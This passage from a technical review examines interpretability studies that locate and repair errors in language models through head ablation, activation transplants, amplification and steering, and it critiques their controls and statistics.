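To see which stage had failed, Qu and Gomes sampled 60 wrong answers after removing all 297 planning heads and 60 after removing the random heads. Two annotators independently labelled each answer using the problem and the model's reasoning, without knowing which heads were missing. An answer counted as a planning failure only if both agreed that the model had read the problem correctly but used the wrong operations or left some out. Planning failures made up 91% of the sampled errors without the planning heads and 10% without the random heads.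 The other errors in the random group were mostly misreadings and arithmetic mistakes.

One problem produced both kinds of error. Fog covers 3 miles of a city every 398 minutes, and the model has to say how long it takes to cover all 42 miles. The correct answer is 5,572 minutes. With randomly chosen heads disabled, the model divided 398 by 3 and multiplied by 42, but made a small arithmetic error and answered 5,570. With the planning heads disabled, it worked out the time per mile correctly, then answered that the whole city would also take 398 minutes.

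Because the labelling was blind, the annotators' expectations are unlikely to have produced this result. Requiring both annotators to agree could only lower the two percentages, so it doesn't explain the high figure for the planning heads. Qu and Gomes do not report how often the annotators disagreed.

A bigger weakness is that the random heads came from outside layers 23 to 36, while the planning heads make up roughly three in ten of the heads inside those layers. Removing that many random heads from the same layers might also have caused planning errors. The two samples of errors also differ because the model failed nearly every problem without its planning heads, but only about 95 of 4,752 without the random ones, and those few may have been problems it could barely solve with all its heads intact.

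Qu and Gomes also did not run the reverse test of removing the heads that bring in the numbers, which should leave the plan intact but put the wrong numbers into it. They repeated the main ablation in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, where removing one of the two groups of planning heads again reduced accuracy to zero. In Gemma it was the group that worked towards the irrelevant number, and in Qwen the group that worked against it. The annotators labelled only Llama's errors.

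### When the type of error is misleading

Removing attention heads can cause errors at more than one stage of reasoning. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) tests Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small model, on 32 word problems. Removing the heads that seemed most important for written reasoning cut accuracy from 66% to zero, while removing random heads cut it to 38%. Without the selected heads, the model sometimes left out the phrase that introduces the answer, mixed in details from the solved example in the prompt, or garbled numbers. These heads seem to support several functions.

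Even a distinctive type of error can be misleading. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for heads whose removal makes a model talk like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in fragments, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers asked 11 models to retell Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich. Removing certain heads led to Broca-like answers in 15 of 22 cases and Wernicke-like answers in 17.

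These results don't show that one set of heads handles grammar and the other handles meaning. For the same model and prompt, the two sets typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller set. When the researchers gave the damaged models other prompts, the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. The search had looked for any combination of heads that produced a certain kind of error on one prompt, so the results are weak evidence of what those heads normally do.

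This problem affects the word-problem study less. Qu and Gomes did not choose heads by the type of error their removal caused, and they found planning errors across many problems.

### Matching objects or relations

A model can also need a component for one way of answering but not for another. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, showed models two pictures with the same made-up name, then asked which of two new pictures the name also fitted. One, which they call the relational match, kept the pattern (such as small, large, small) but used different objects. The other, the object match, reused the original objects in a different pattern.

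To find the heads behind the choice between the object match and the relational match in Gemma 4 26B, Minegishi and colleagues patched one head at a time between two versions of each question, with the relational match as Image A in one and Image B in the other. Two heads stood out. Head 12.11, a little before the middle of the model's 30 layers, pushed the model towards the object match, while head 28.12, near the end, pushed it towards the relational match. In several models, the similarity between representations of the pictures also reflected the objects in early layers and the pattern in later ones. The researchers conclude that two circuits compete, and that direct answers depend on which is stronger.

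The researchers then set the outputs of the strongest relational heads to zero and asked the model for 60 choices in each condition, either directly or after written reasoning. The table shows how often the model chose the relational match.

| Removed heads | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 28.12 | 86.7% | 100% |
| 28.12, 28.7 and 19.2 | 50% | 100% |

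With the relational heads disabled, the accuracy of the model's direct answers fell to chance. The competition account predicts that it would instead fall towards zero, because the object circuit would take over and the model would choose the object match most of the time. Every question appeared with the pictures in both orders, so a model would score 50% by guessing or by always choosing the same letter.

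The heads may therefore carry the chosen letter to the output instead of recognising the pattern. If so, removing them stops the model from passing on its answer. The patching experiment could not separate these roles, because the two versions of a question differed only in which letter was right. A better test would change the pattern but keep the correct letter the same. The table also has no comparison with random heads, but on a separate set of grid puzzles, removing the same three heads lowered accuracy more than removing three random ones.

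The last column shows that these heads are necessary only for direct answers. When the model writes out its reasoning, it can describe the pattern in words and use that text to choose a picture. Minegishi and colleagues do not establish which components do this. Researchers who report an ablation result therefore need to specify how the model was answering. If Gemma chose wrongly after written reasoning, these three heads would not be an obvious place to look for the cause.

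However, writing out the reasoning doesn't always compensate for the missing heads. Without its planning heads, Llama solved only 2% of the word problems, even though it wrote out every step. One likely reason is that each new step also requires the model to choose an operation. Llama also had far more heads removed than Gemma, 297 compared with three.

### From induced failures to natural errors

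Disabling part of a model shows what can go wrong without that part, but the same mistake can have a different cause when it occurs naturally. A model might leave out a multiplication because its planning heads worked badly, or because an earlier layer encoded the question incorrectly and passed them the wrong information. In many of GPT-2's natural errors on the John and Mary task, other heads had altered the input to the S-Inhibition Heads, and ablating the S-Inhibition Heads would not have revealed this.

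Ablation also changes a component much more than normal use is likely to. Many of these experiments use only problems that the model solves. Chen and colleagues say that their findings describe successful reasoning and do not address how models fail.

Researchers can connect a component to natural errors only by testing it on those errors. Qu and Gomes took 346 of the model's errors on problems with an irrelevant clause and paired each with a version of the same problem that had a harmless clause and that the model solved. Replacing the question's activations with those from the solved version had its full effect through layer 22, but only 10% of that effect by layer 36. The irrelevant clause therefore seems to affect the answer in the same layers where the model forms its plan.

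They also doubled the output of the planning heads on problems that the model had got wrong. Doubling the 134 heads that suppressed the irrelevant number corrected 51% of the errors, compared with 19% for random heads from other layers. But doubling the 163 heads that promoted the number also corrected 33%, which would be surprising if those heads caused the errors simply by promoting it. Qu and Gomes point out that they had measured only each head's direct effect on one word through its attention to the clause, whereas doubling its output changes all of its effects throughout the answer. In Qwen2.5 14B, doubling the two groups corrected 26% and 24% of errors, only slightly more than the 21% for random heads.

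The induced and natural errors may also be different kinds of planning failure. In the fog problem, the damaged model left out an operation it needed. When a problem contains an irrelevant clause, the intact model usually uses a number it should have ignored. The first error could come from losing the whole plan, and the second from adding one extra number to a plan that otherwise works.

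## Correcting errors on one narrow task

A repair changes a model's internals so that it correctly answers a question it would otherwise get wrong. But such a change can correct the answer for reasons unrelated to the original fault. For example, doubling randomly chosen attention heads corrected some of Llama's errors on word problems.

### Four kinds of repair

Most repairs replace a component's output, written h here, with something else.

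| Repair | What replaces h |
|---|---|
| Transplant | The same component's output from a run that succeeds |
| Removal | Zero or an average value |
| Amplification | αh, with α greater than 1 |
| Steering | h + αd, where d is a fixed direction |

A transplant is activation patching applied to a natural error. The experiment on failed analogies was a variant that copied vectors between words within one prompt. Transplants are useful for diagnosis but less useful in practice, since anyone who has a prompt that the model answers correctly could use that prompt instead.

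Removing a component can correct errors caused by its interference. Reducing a single refusal feature, for example, restored most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's multiple-choice answers, and *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) applies the idea to attention heads in longer chains of reasoning. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found possible targets for removal in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that had to count how often a letter appears in a word. Probes could read the count from early and middle layers, but MLPs in the last two layers lowered the right answer's logit. But the Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to almost everything, so these MLPs may promote "1" whatever the word is. Removing them would help only if the rest of the model produced the correct count.

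Amplification relies on a component that already promotes the right answer but has too little influence. Steering needs a direction that represents the desired change. *COMPASS* (2026) uses a direction that separates a model's correct attempts from its incorrect ones, and applies it only to attention heads where doing so changes the generated answer.

### Three controls

The first baseline for a repair is a random change of the same size in a similar place, because random changes sometimes help by themselves. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions produced modest gains on three tasks, including MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares each steering direction with five random ones of the same length. The real directions had a much larger effect with the original answer format, but their average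 advantage vanished when the format was reversed. This suggests that a direction's effect can depend on how answers are labelled as well as on what they mean.

Researchers also need to test a repair on held-out questions, which were not used to choose its layer, components or strength. These questions should include different wordings, because steering often fails when the prompt changes, as *SteerCheck* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

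The remaining control is to apply the same change to questions the model already answers correctly. In normal use, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so the change would affect the correct ones too.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) used all three controls in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They studied solutions in which the model wrote one wrong plus or minus sign but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. One task was calculating a determinant, a number computed from a grid of numbers. Qwen2.5 72B gave 323 instead of 83 for one determinant because it wrote a minus sign where it should have written a plus. The other task was integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign each time it is applied.

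The researchers replayed each solution up to the sign and, in a few late layers, subtracted a direction that favoured "minus". They fixed the layers, the direction and the criteria for success before scoring 2,253 held-out cases. Random directions of the same size changed only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs. The table gives the results for the real direction at its highest strength, with both batches of cases combined.

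| Model | Determinants: wrong minus signs changed | Determinants: correct minus signs broken | Integrals: wrong minus signs changed | Integrals: correct minus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 59% | 54% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% | 63% | 76% | 75% |
| Phi-4 14B | 3% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 95% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28% | 42% | 37% | 0% |

On determinants, this intervention broke a larger share of correct minus signs than it changed wrong ones in four of the five models. Without the columns for correct signs, it would look like a useful repair in those four. In Llama, it broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs and none of 72 correct plus signs, so the direction seems to represent "write a minus" rather than "this sign is wrong". The main exception is Qwen on integrals, where the intervention changed 13 of 35 wrong signs and broke no correct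 ones, though the researchers scored only the sign and not the finished solution.

An error can be easy to locate but hard to correct, as in Phi-4. In at least 97% of its errors, support for the wrong sign peaked in the last quarter of the layers, the highest share of any model. But about 15 layers contributed to the sign, and on determinants the wrong sign led by a median of 17.8 logits, which makes it roughly 50 million times as likely as the alternative.

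### Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?

Some language models say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct made this mistake in some prompt formats but not others. It always failed when the question came between "Q:" and "A:", and nearly always in the model's official chat format. It was always right when the question was followed only by "Answer:".

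Copying a whole layer's activations from the successful format into the failing one produced gibberish. Copying only the attention part of layer 10 made the model answer correctly in 1,000 of 1,000 trials. Doing the same in layer 9 or 11 failed. Copying from the failing format into the successful one produced the error in every trial.

The paper describes this as both a transplant of attention patterns and a transplant of attention outputs, but only a transplant of patterns would show that the fault lies in which positions the heads attend to.

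Sandoval reports two sharp thresholds. Replacing less than 60% of the attention pattern never worked, and replacing 60% or more always did. Likewise, seven even-numbered heads were never enough, while any eight of the 16 were. Odd-numbered heads failed in every combination. But the paper contradicts itself on how many heads the repair needs:

| Part of the paper | Heads needed |
|---|---|
| Abstract, list of contributions and main section on heads | Any 8 even-numbered heads |
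| An earlier paragraph of the introduction | All 32, with no smaller set achieving even partial success |
| Chart of heads tested individually | Any 1 even-numbered head |

The public record lists only one version of the paper, submitted on 26 August 2025, so the differences don't come from separate versions. The section on heads opens with the question of why all 32 "appeared necessary", so eight is probably the later finding and the statement about 32 is probably left over from an earlier draft. That doesn't explain why the chart conflicts with a table that gives a success rate of 0% for single heads.

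The evidence for "any eight" is also uncertain. Sandoval says that the tests covered every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads, with 50 trials each, which would be about 6.5 million runs. But the paper reports a total computing time of four to five hours, with prompts processed one at a time. Finishing in that time would require more than 360 runs per second, so the tests probably covered far fewer combinations. The even-odd split is also surprising, because whether a head's number is even or odd doesn't affect how the model computes.

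The 1,000 successful trials provide little more evidence than a single success would. As in Venkatesh's counting study, the model always chose the most likely next token, so repeating the same question with the same change should give the same result. The paper's 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% assumes the trials are independent, so it cannot show how often the repair would work on other comparisons. Sandoval also ran several other models ten times each on one prompt, but reports error rates such as 85% and 95%, which ten runs cannot produce.

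Repeating one prompt could also explain the sharp thresholds. Suppose each additional head raises the right answer's logit slightly. The output stays wrong until that logit exceeds the wrong answer's, then stays right, so the success rate jumps from 0% to 100% even though the change inside the model is gradual. Measuring the logit difference as each head is added would show whether the model switches between two modes, as Sandoval suggests.

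Sandoval tried four other pairs of numbers. The model answered three correctly without the transplant, and the transplant did not correct its error on the fourth, 10.9 and 10.11. The transplant therefore worked on one of the two pairs that needed it, although the text describes this as success on 80% of the pairs. A better test would use many pairs in both orders, including some where the longer number is larger, such as 9.8 and 9.91. A change that merely made the model choose the shorter number would correct the original answer but get those pairs wrong.

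Other attempts to correct the same error were less successful. Sandoval suspected eight neurons of causing it, but steering them failed. In earlier work, the research organisation Transluce had reduced the error rate by 21% by suppressing neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and Bible verses.

*Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, NYU Tandon's summary of the paper, reports a 60% improvement in accuracy with no effect on overall performance. In the paper, 60% is the share of the attention pattern that has to be replaced, and the paper does not test overall performance.

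### Strengthening the reliable heads

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) developed RASteer to correct errors that models make when closing brackets in computer code. It strengthens heads that usually favour the right answer. After "print(str(str(str(691", for example, a model needs to write four closing brackets. The seven models in the study have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the model has to choose among four tokens.

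All seven models were almost perfect when the answer was one or two brackets. When it was four brackets, the four GPT-2 models scored 0%, Llama 2 7B 1%, Pythia 6.9B 83% and CodeLlama 7B 87%. The researchers converted each head's output directly into logits, which are scores for each token. In CodeLlama, head 30.0 favoured the right token almost every time, whereas the full model averaged 96% across the four sub-tasks. Rai and colleagues conclude that the models have sound mechanisms for this task, but that faulty ones can outweigh them.

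An invented example shows how this can happen. The right answer is four brackets:

| | Votes for four | Votes for three |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable head | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Unreliable head A | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Unreliable head B | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Total with the reliable head multiplied by 1.5 | 4.0 | 3.45 |

The model first chooses three brackets, then switches to the correct answer, four, when the reliable head has more influence. If the next prompt needs three brackets, the reliable head gives 2.0 votes to three and 0.5 to four, so strengthening it still helps. Adding the same number of votes for four on every prompt would correct the first answer but could cause an error on the second.

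RASteer chooses and strengthens heads in four steps:

1. For each of the four sub-tasks, it measures how often a head gives the right token the most votes. It then counts the sub-tasks in which the head is right at least 70% of the time.
2. It ranks the heads by that count.
3. It orders heads with the same count by their F1 score, 2PR / (P + R). A head "promotes" a token if it gives that token at least half as many votes as its favourite token. Recall, R, is how often the head promotes the right token when that token is needed. Precision, P, is how often the tokens it promotes are right.
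4. It multiplies the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen on a separate set of prompts.

The method strengthens the same heads on every prompt, so using it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on all four sub-tasks, except GPT-2 small on four brackets. Strengthening MLP neurons instead did little, especially in the smaller models.

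The 150 test prompts for each sub-task were new, but they differed from the training prompts only in the three-digit number to be printed, which does not affect the brackets. As with 9.8 and 9.11, a score of 100% may therefore mean only that the model got one sentence right. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial data may exaggerate the benefit.

They checked for wider damage with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With 20 heads strengthened, CodeLlama solved one problem fewer, Pythia solved one more and Llama 2 solved nine more. Strengthening up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5%. The test could not detect damage to the GPT-2 models, which account for most of the large gains, because they could not solve any of the problems even before their heads were strengthened.

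The main comparison for RASteer was with heads chosen by activation patching. The two methods worked about equally well in models with more than a billion parameters, but the heads chosen by patching were much less useful in smaller models. Amplifying ten RASteer heads raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on four brackets to about 100%, but also amplifying five heads that patching had found at earlier positions cut it to 4%. Later heads may need the information from those five heads at its normal strength, so amplifying a head can hurt accuracy even if the task depends on that head.

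Rai and colleagues also tested the method on arithmetic with two numbers, strengthening the 30 heads with the highest recall.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.5% → 17.5% | 19.7% → 23.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25.4% → 31.7% | 0% → 2.5% | 14.4% → 34.7% | 19.9% → 34.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.3% → 84.3% | 87.9% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 80.1% | 78.2% → 79.9% |

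The largest gain was 20 percentage points, but most were small. One likely reason is that amplification can only help if some heads already favour the right answer. Even after its best improvement, Pythia got about two-thirds of the multiplication problems wrong.

### Answers a model recognises but doesn't give

In some errors, a model rates the right option as most likely but writes a different answer when asked directly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability Is Not Realization*, found a notable number of these failures in 27 of 284 combinations of model and task. They then chose six cases and set the output of one MLP to zero in each. For comparison, they zeroed the attention output of the same layer. They also zeroed the MLP on questions the model had answered correctly.

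| Model and test | MLP layer | Errors repaired: MLP | Errors repaired: attention | Healthy answers broken by silencing the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, LogiQA | 39 | 90.0% | 0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B, LogiQA | 29 | 85.9% | 23.6% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, low-precision version, LogiQA | 29 | 83.1% | 4.2% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, PIQA | 10 | 87.5% | 17.5% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Challenge | 20 | 67.6% | 33.8% | 1.3% |
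| Llama 3.1 8B, pruned, PIQA | 20 | 92.0% | 36.0% | 0% |

LogiQA tests logical reasoning, PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge, and ARC-Challenge tests school science. The last case is partly artificial because the researchers created the failure by pruning the model (removing some of its weights).

PIQA questions have only two options, so any change that makes a model switch its answer will correct it if it was wrong. But silencing the MLP left at least 97% of the already correct PIQA answers unchanged, so it did not simply reverse the model's choices.

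Li and colleagues also pushed the output of one MLP in opposite directions in six cases, four of them from the table above. Pushing one way corrected 42.5 to 97.5% of the errors, and pushing the other way induced errors in 10 to 97.5% of the correct answers. The evidence was strongest in Gemma 4 12B, where the intervention corrected 95% of errors and induced errors in 97.5% of correct answers. In Qwen2.5 3B, it corrected 70% of errors but induced errors in only 10% of correct answers. The paper reports results for one selected push strength in each case, with 20 to 40 questions per group. If the researchers chose the strength using the same questions, the rates may be too high.

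They then tested whether a few units within each MLP were responsible. In four of the six original cases, 32 units were enough to recover at least 87.5% of the effect of silencing the whole MLP. In the other two, they recovered only 5.6% and 34.3%. Random sets of 32 units had little effect, but they would normally carry much less of the MLP's output than the selected units, which carried 13.5 to 19.7%. A control matched on both number of units and share of output would show whether the selected units matter because of what they output or how much they output.

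The repairs suggest that other parts of these models already favoured the right answer and that one MLP overrode it. The models' ability to recognise the right answer doesn't prove this on its own, because the researchers tested recognition by asking the question in a different way, and the models may use different computations to answer it.

Silencing the MLP would improve a model's overall score only if these errors were common enough. In Gemma 4 12B, silencing it corrected 86% of these errors but made 12% of correct answers wrong. At those rates, the model would need to make at least one such error for every seven correct answers for the corrections to offset the new errors.

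## Correcting errors across many problems

In most of the repairs described so far, researchers knew what kind of error they wanted to correct and chose which component to change accordingly. A general repair method has to detect likely errors on its own, choose what to change, and leave correct answers alone.

### Errors in longer chains of reasoning

*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, published in January 2026, comes closest to this kind of repair. It studies problems that use a familiar method but need more steps than a model is likely to have seen in training, such as multiplying longer numbers. The researchers tested four models on seven tasks of adjustable length, and the models wrote out their steps.

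Longer solutions should fail more often, because every step is another chance to go wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would solve 90% of 10-step problems but only 61% of 50-step problems. The researchers sorted the errors in this study into about 5 to 10 types per task, and one or two types accounted for most of the errors on each task. In Qwen2.5 7B, the dominant types became more common as problems got longer, while the others changed little. One task required tracking an odd-or-even state through a list of actions by different people. With 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name.

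This concentration makes the errors easier to study, because researchers can compare right and wrong predictions at the same kind of token. They did this in most detail for Qwen2.5 7B on the odd-or-even task. They found heads near the output, mostly in layers 20 to 26, that write the answer into the residual stream. Right and wrong predictions shared six of the ten strongest heads. When the prediction was wrong, two of these heads, 22.1 and 23.11, still strongly promoted the right token. On average, the right token ranked about fourth in the vocabulary and the wrong one about second.

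Earlier heads affected which token the model predicted. To find them, the researchers set one head's output to zero at every position and measured the change in the probability of the model's original prediction. A few heads in layers 0 and 3 supported every prediction, right or wrong. Apart from these, the heads that supported right predictions were almost entirely different from those that supported wrong ones, which the researchers call "erroneous processing" heads. Removing one of these, such as head 0.7 or 13.14, raised the right token's probability by about 0.6 on average in the cases the model had got wrong. In new samples from two tasks, removing such a head corrected many wrong predictions and largely preserved the right ones.

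As with other ablations, these results don't show what the heads compute. Three of the four heads with the largest effect are in the first layer, which feeds every later layer, so a wrong answer could depend on them for many reasons. There is better evidence that removing the heads lets the normal mechanism determine the answer, since 14 of the 15 most important heads after the correction were the same as in predictions that were right from the start.

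### Choosing a repair during the answer

The researchers turned this into an automatic repair. For each model, they first listed 8 to 10 heads whose removal corrected several types of error across five of the tasks. The repair then works as follows while the model writes its answer:

1. At each token, it calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and higher when several tokens compete. Errors at the important positions tended to have higher entropy.
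2. If the entropy exceeds a fixed threshold, a classifier reads the text so far and scores the heads on the list. The classifier is a small language model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, that the researchers trained on earlier errors to predict which removals would give the right token.
3. The repair removes each of the three highest-scoring heads in a separate run, and the three resulting predictions vote on the token.
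4. The model continues from that token with all its heads intact.

The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the repair. The classifier's training data included errors from the first five tasks but not the last two. The bottom row gives the average when the researchers supplied the repair with the exact locations of the errors.

| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Phi-3 | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
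| Odd or even | 48.3 → 60.4 | 51.2 → 55.8 | 70.0 → 82.0 | 98.7 → 100 |
| Long multiplication | 43.0 → 48.2 | 8.1 → 11.5 | 0 → 0 | 24.7 → 29.3 |
| Joining last letters of words | 11.7 → 16.2 | 53.1 → 56.1 | 81.0 → 82.3 | 67.5 → 68.0 |
| Coding: folder commands | 56.8 → 66.6 | 9.2 → 11.2 | 15.2 → 28.2 | 96.9 → 97.0 |
| Long sums | 39.2 → 46.0 | 1.0 → 4.0 | 22.9 → 39.4 | 92.7 → 93.6 |
| Counting objects (new) | 52.0 → 56.0 | 30.9 → 45.0 | 68.8 → 67.8 | 85.0 → 88.1 |
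| Coding: counting students (new) | 41.1 → 46.0 | 72.0 → 76.0 | 4.5 → 7.8 | 98.0 → 99.0 |
| Average | 41.7 → 48.5 | 32.2 → 37.1 | 37.5 → 43.9 | 80.5 → 82.1 |
| Average, errors located in advance | 61.3 | 41.7 | 49.3 | 86.1 |

Accuracy rose in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Many of the gains were small, and each task had only about 100 problems, so a change of one or two points could be due to chance. The average gain was 5.2 points on the five training tasks and 4.2 on the two new ones. Without Phi-3's 14-point gain at counting objects, the average on the new tasks would be 2.8.

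The classifier also chose less reliably on new tasks. When the researchers tested it on errors, it chose a head whose removal gave the right token in 75 to 87% of cases on the training tasks and 36 to 82% on the new ones. It did worst for Llama, the only model that lost accuracy on a task.

Detecting errors seems to be a bigger obstacle than choosing heads. The automatic version achieved only 29 to 54% of the average gain possible when the repair was given the error locations. Even with those locations, Qwen2.5 7B failed on almost four in ten problems. Llama solved no long multiplications in any condition, which may mean that it had no working mechanism for the repair to release.

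Two comparisons suggest that the choice of head matters. In Qwen2.5 7B, choosing heads at random gave smaller gains on the three tasks where the researchers tried it. Banning the model's first choice of token and drawing another helped slightly on the odd-or-even task but substantially lowered accuracy on multiplication and folder commands. The gains don't come just from making the model choose again when it is uncertain.

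### Missed clinical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had less success with a more realistic task. Models read 400 patient cases and had to flag those that needed urgent attention, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 harmless. Qwen2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards (45.1%). Steerling-8B, which has a built-in layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that users can adjust, flagged 51 (35.4%).

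In Qwen, a probe could separate the hazardous cases from the harmless ones almost perfectly. Its AUROC was 0.982, meaning that if one hazardous and one harmless case were drawn at random, the probe would score the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has nearly all the knowledge it needs but often fails to act on it. They tried to close this gap in four ways:

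- In Steerling-8B, they changed the values of 20 concepts associated with the type of hazard.
- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and raised the 20 features most strongly associated with hazards.
- They took the average activation in hazards that Qwen had caught, subtracted the average in hazards it had missed, and added the resulting direction at layer 22. They call this activation patching, but in the terms used here it is steering.
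- They did the same at layer 23, where the probe worked best, and tried greater strengths.

The table gives the best result for each method, with random changes for comparison. The Steerling figures cover only the 132 hazards in cases a physician wrote for the study.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
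| Steerling: random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The best method raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 of 144 (45.1% to 55.6%), but it left 60 of the original misses uncorrected. At a strength of 1, the same direction corrected five misses and lost five detections, no better than a random direction. The random direction was not tested at strength 10, but its poor result at strength 5 suggests that the improvement is real.

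Even that improvement may be overstated. The researchers calculated the direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on new patients. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. Qwen had already flagged 40 harmless cases, and steering that made it more likely to flag any case would catch more hazards without making it better at telling them from harmless cases.

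The gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output may also be smaller than it looks, because the scoring program searched for keywords and missed some warnings, for instance when the model advised contacting the patient's doctor instead of addressing the patient directly. A refined program put Qwen's original detection rate at 72.9%, which suggests that about 40 of the 79 "misses" did contain a warning. Some of the corrections could therefore be changes in wording.

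Second, the probe may have used clues unrelated to medical danger. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A rule that called every physician-written case hazardous would have an AUROC of about 0.83 without using any medical content. Testing the probe separately on each source would show how much of its performance depends on this difference.

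The failed methods don't all fail for the same reason. In Steerling-8B, the best setting turned the hazard concepts off, although turning them on should help if the model relied on them. Basu and colleagues found that nearly all concept values were close to zero, so the concept layer probably contributes little to the answer. They suggest the autoencoder had no effect because later layers compensated for the change. But they trained it on only 62,662 tokens, and about 1,455 of its features were active at once, far too many to isolate a concept usefully. An effect of exactly zero could also have a technical cause, since passing activations through an imperfect autoencoder would normally change at least a few answers.

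The study is good evidence against the simple approach of finding a direction that separates successes from failures and pushing every case along it. It is much weaker evidence about circuit-level repair, because none of the four methods identified a circuit for detecting hazards or tested which part of it had failed. The misses could have several causes that need different corrections. The repair for longer reasoning chains at least allowed for this by choosing a head for each context from those whose removal had already corrected errors.

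### Skills that fail to combine

A circuit-level search can also produce repairs without explaining the failure. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) examines models that can perform two operations separately but not together. The researchers taught models to transform strings of digits. For each skill, they trained a block of 20 input vectors and left the model's weights fixed. One skill moves the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which would turn that result into 66747328.

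With both blocks in one prompt, average accuracy was between 0.9% and 6.4% in the four models tested. When the researchers ran the first skill and gave its written output to the second skill in a new prompt, accuracy rose to between 88.2% and 100%, so the models could mostly perform each skill separately.

The researchers then looked for an internal state that would restore the combination. Each test case, which they call a cell, was a pair of skills from one training run in which the first skill's effect had disappeared. In one layer, they replaced the residual stream at the digits, the equals sign or both with values from a run where the first skill still worked. They chose the source, position and layer separately for each cell, then measured accuracy on different inputs.

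In the three smaller models, accuracy rose by at least 10 percentage points in 19 of 30 cells. The study counts such a rise as a success, even if most answers remain wrong. In one of the 19 cells, accuracy reached only 11.4%, while a transplant from a run with the wrong skill reached 20.4%. In the other 18, transplants from the intended source produced accuracy at least 10 points higher than transplants from the wrong one, so the content of the transplant mattered.

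It is less clear what the transplanted content was. In 12 of the 19 successes, the source run included a second operation whose result directly determined the right answer. For example, the source might contain every digit of the answer in inverted form. Such a transplant could supply most of the solution instead of restoring the lost first step. The other seven successes used a source run with only the first skill, so they are better evidence that the model can finish the task once it has the first step's result.

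No single location worked across cells. For each model, the researchers chose the best common location, which was always the digit positions at layer 15, and checked whether a transplant there raised the logit of the right first digit. The transplant outperformed every control in only 7 of 39 cells (nine of the 39 were from a 7-billion-parameter model). This isn't directly comparable to the 19 of 30, because the researchers did not generate full answers at the common location. But the common location was the best one for only 4 of the 39 cells, so a repair at one fixed place would probably miss most failures.

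The paper also rules out some simple explanations. Small groups of attention heads that read the first skill's block were necessary for that skill in only 5 of 21 cases, and transplanting their outputs did not restore the combination. Preventing the model from reading the second skill's block in the early layers did not selectively restore the first skill in any of 22 cells. The cause could still be spread over many components or lie somewhere the researchers did not test.

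Retraining a skill's input vectors worked better but had a similar limit. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, retraining the second skill raised accuracy to 90.4% on the combinations used for the repair. With a held-out first skill, accuracy rose only from 5.7% to 10.4%. Retraining could also stop a skill from working on its own. When the researchers retrained a skill on eight examples of a combination and none of its original task, its median accuracy on that task fell to between 0.9% and 23.0%. Including the original task kept it at 88.9% or higher.

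### Repairs that need a fresh reference

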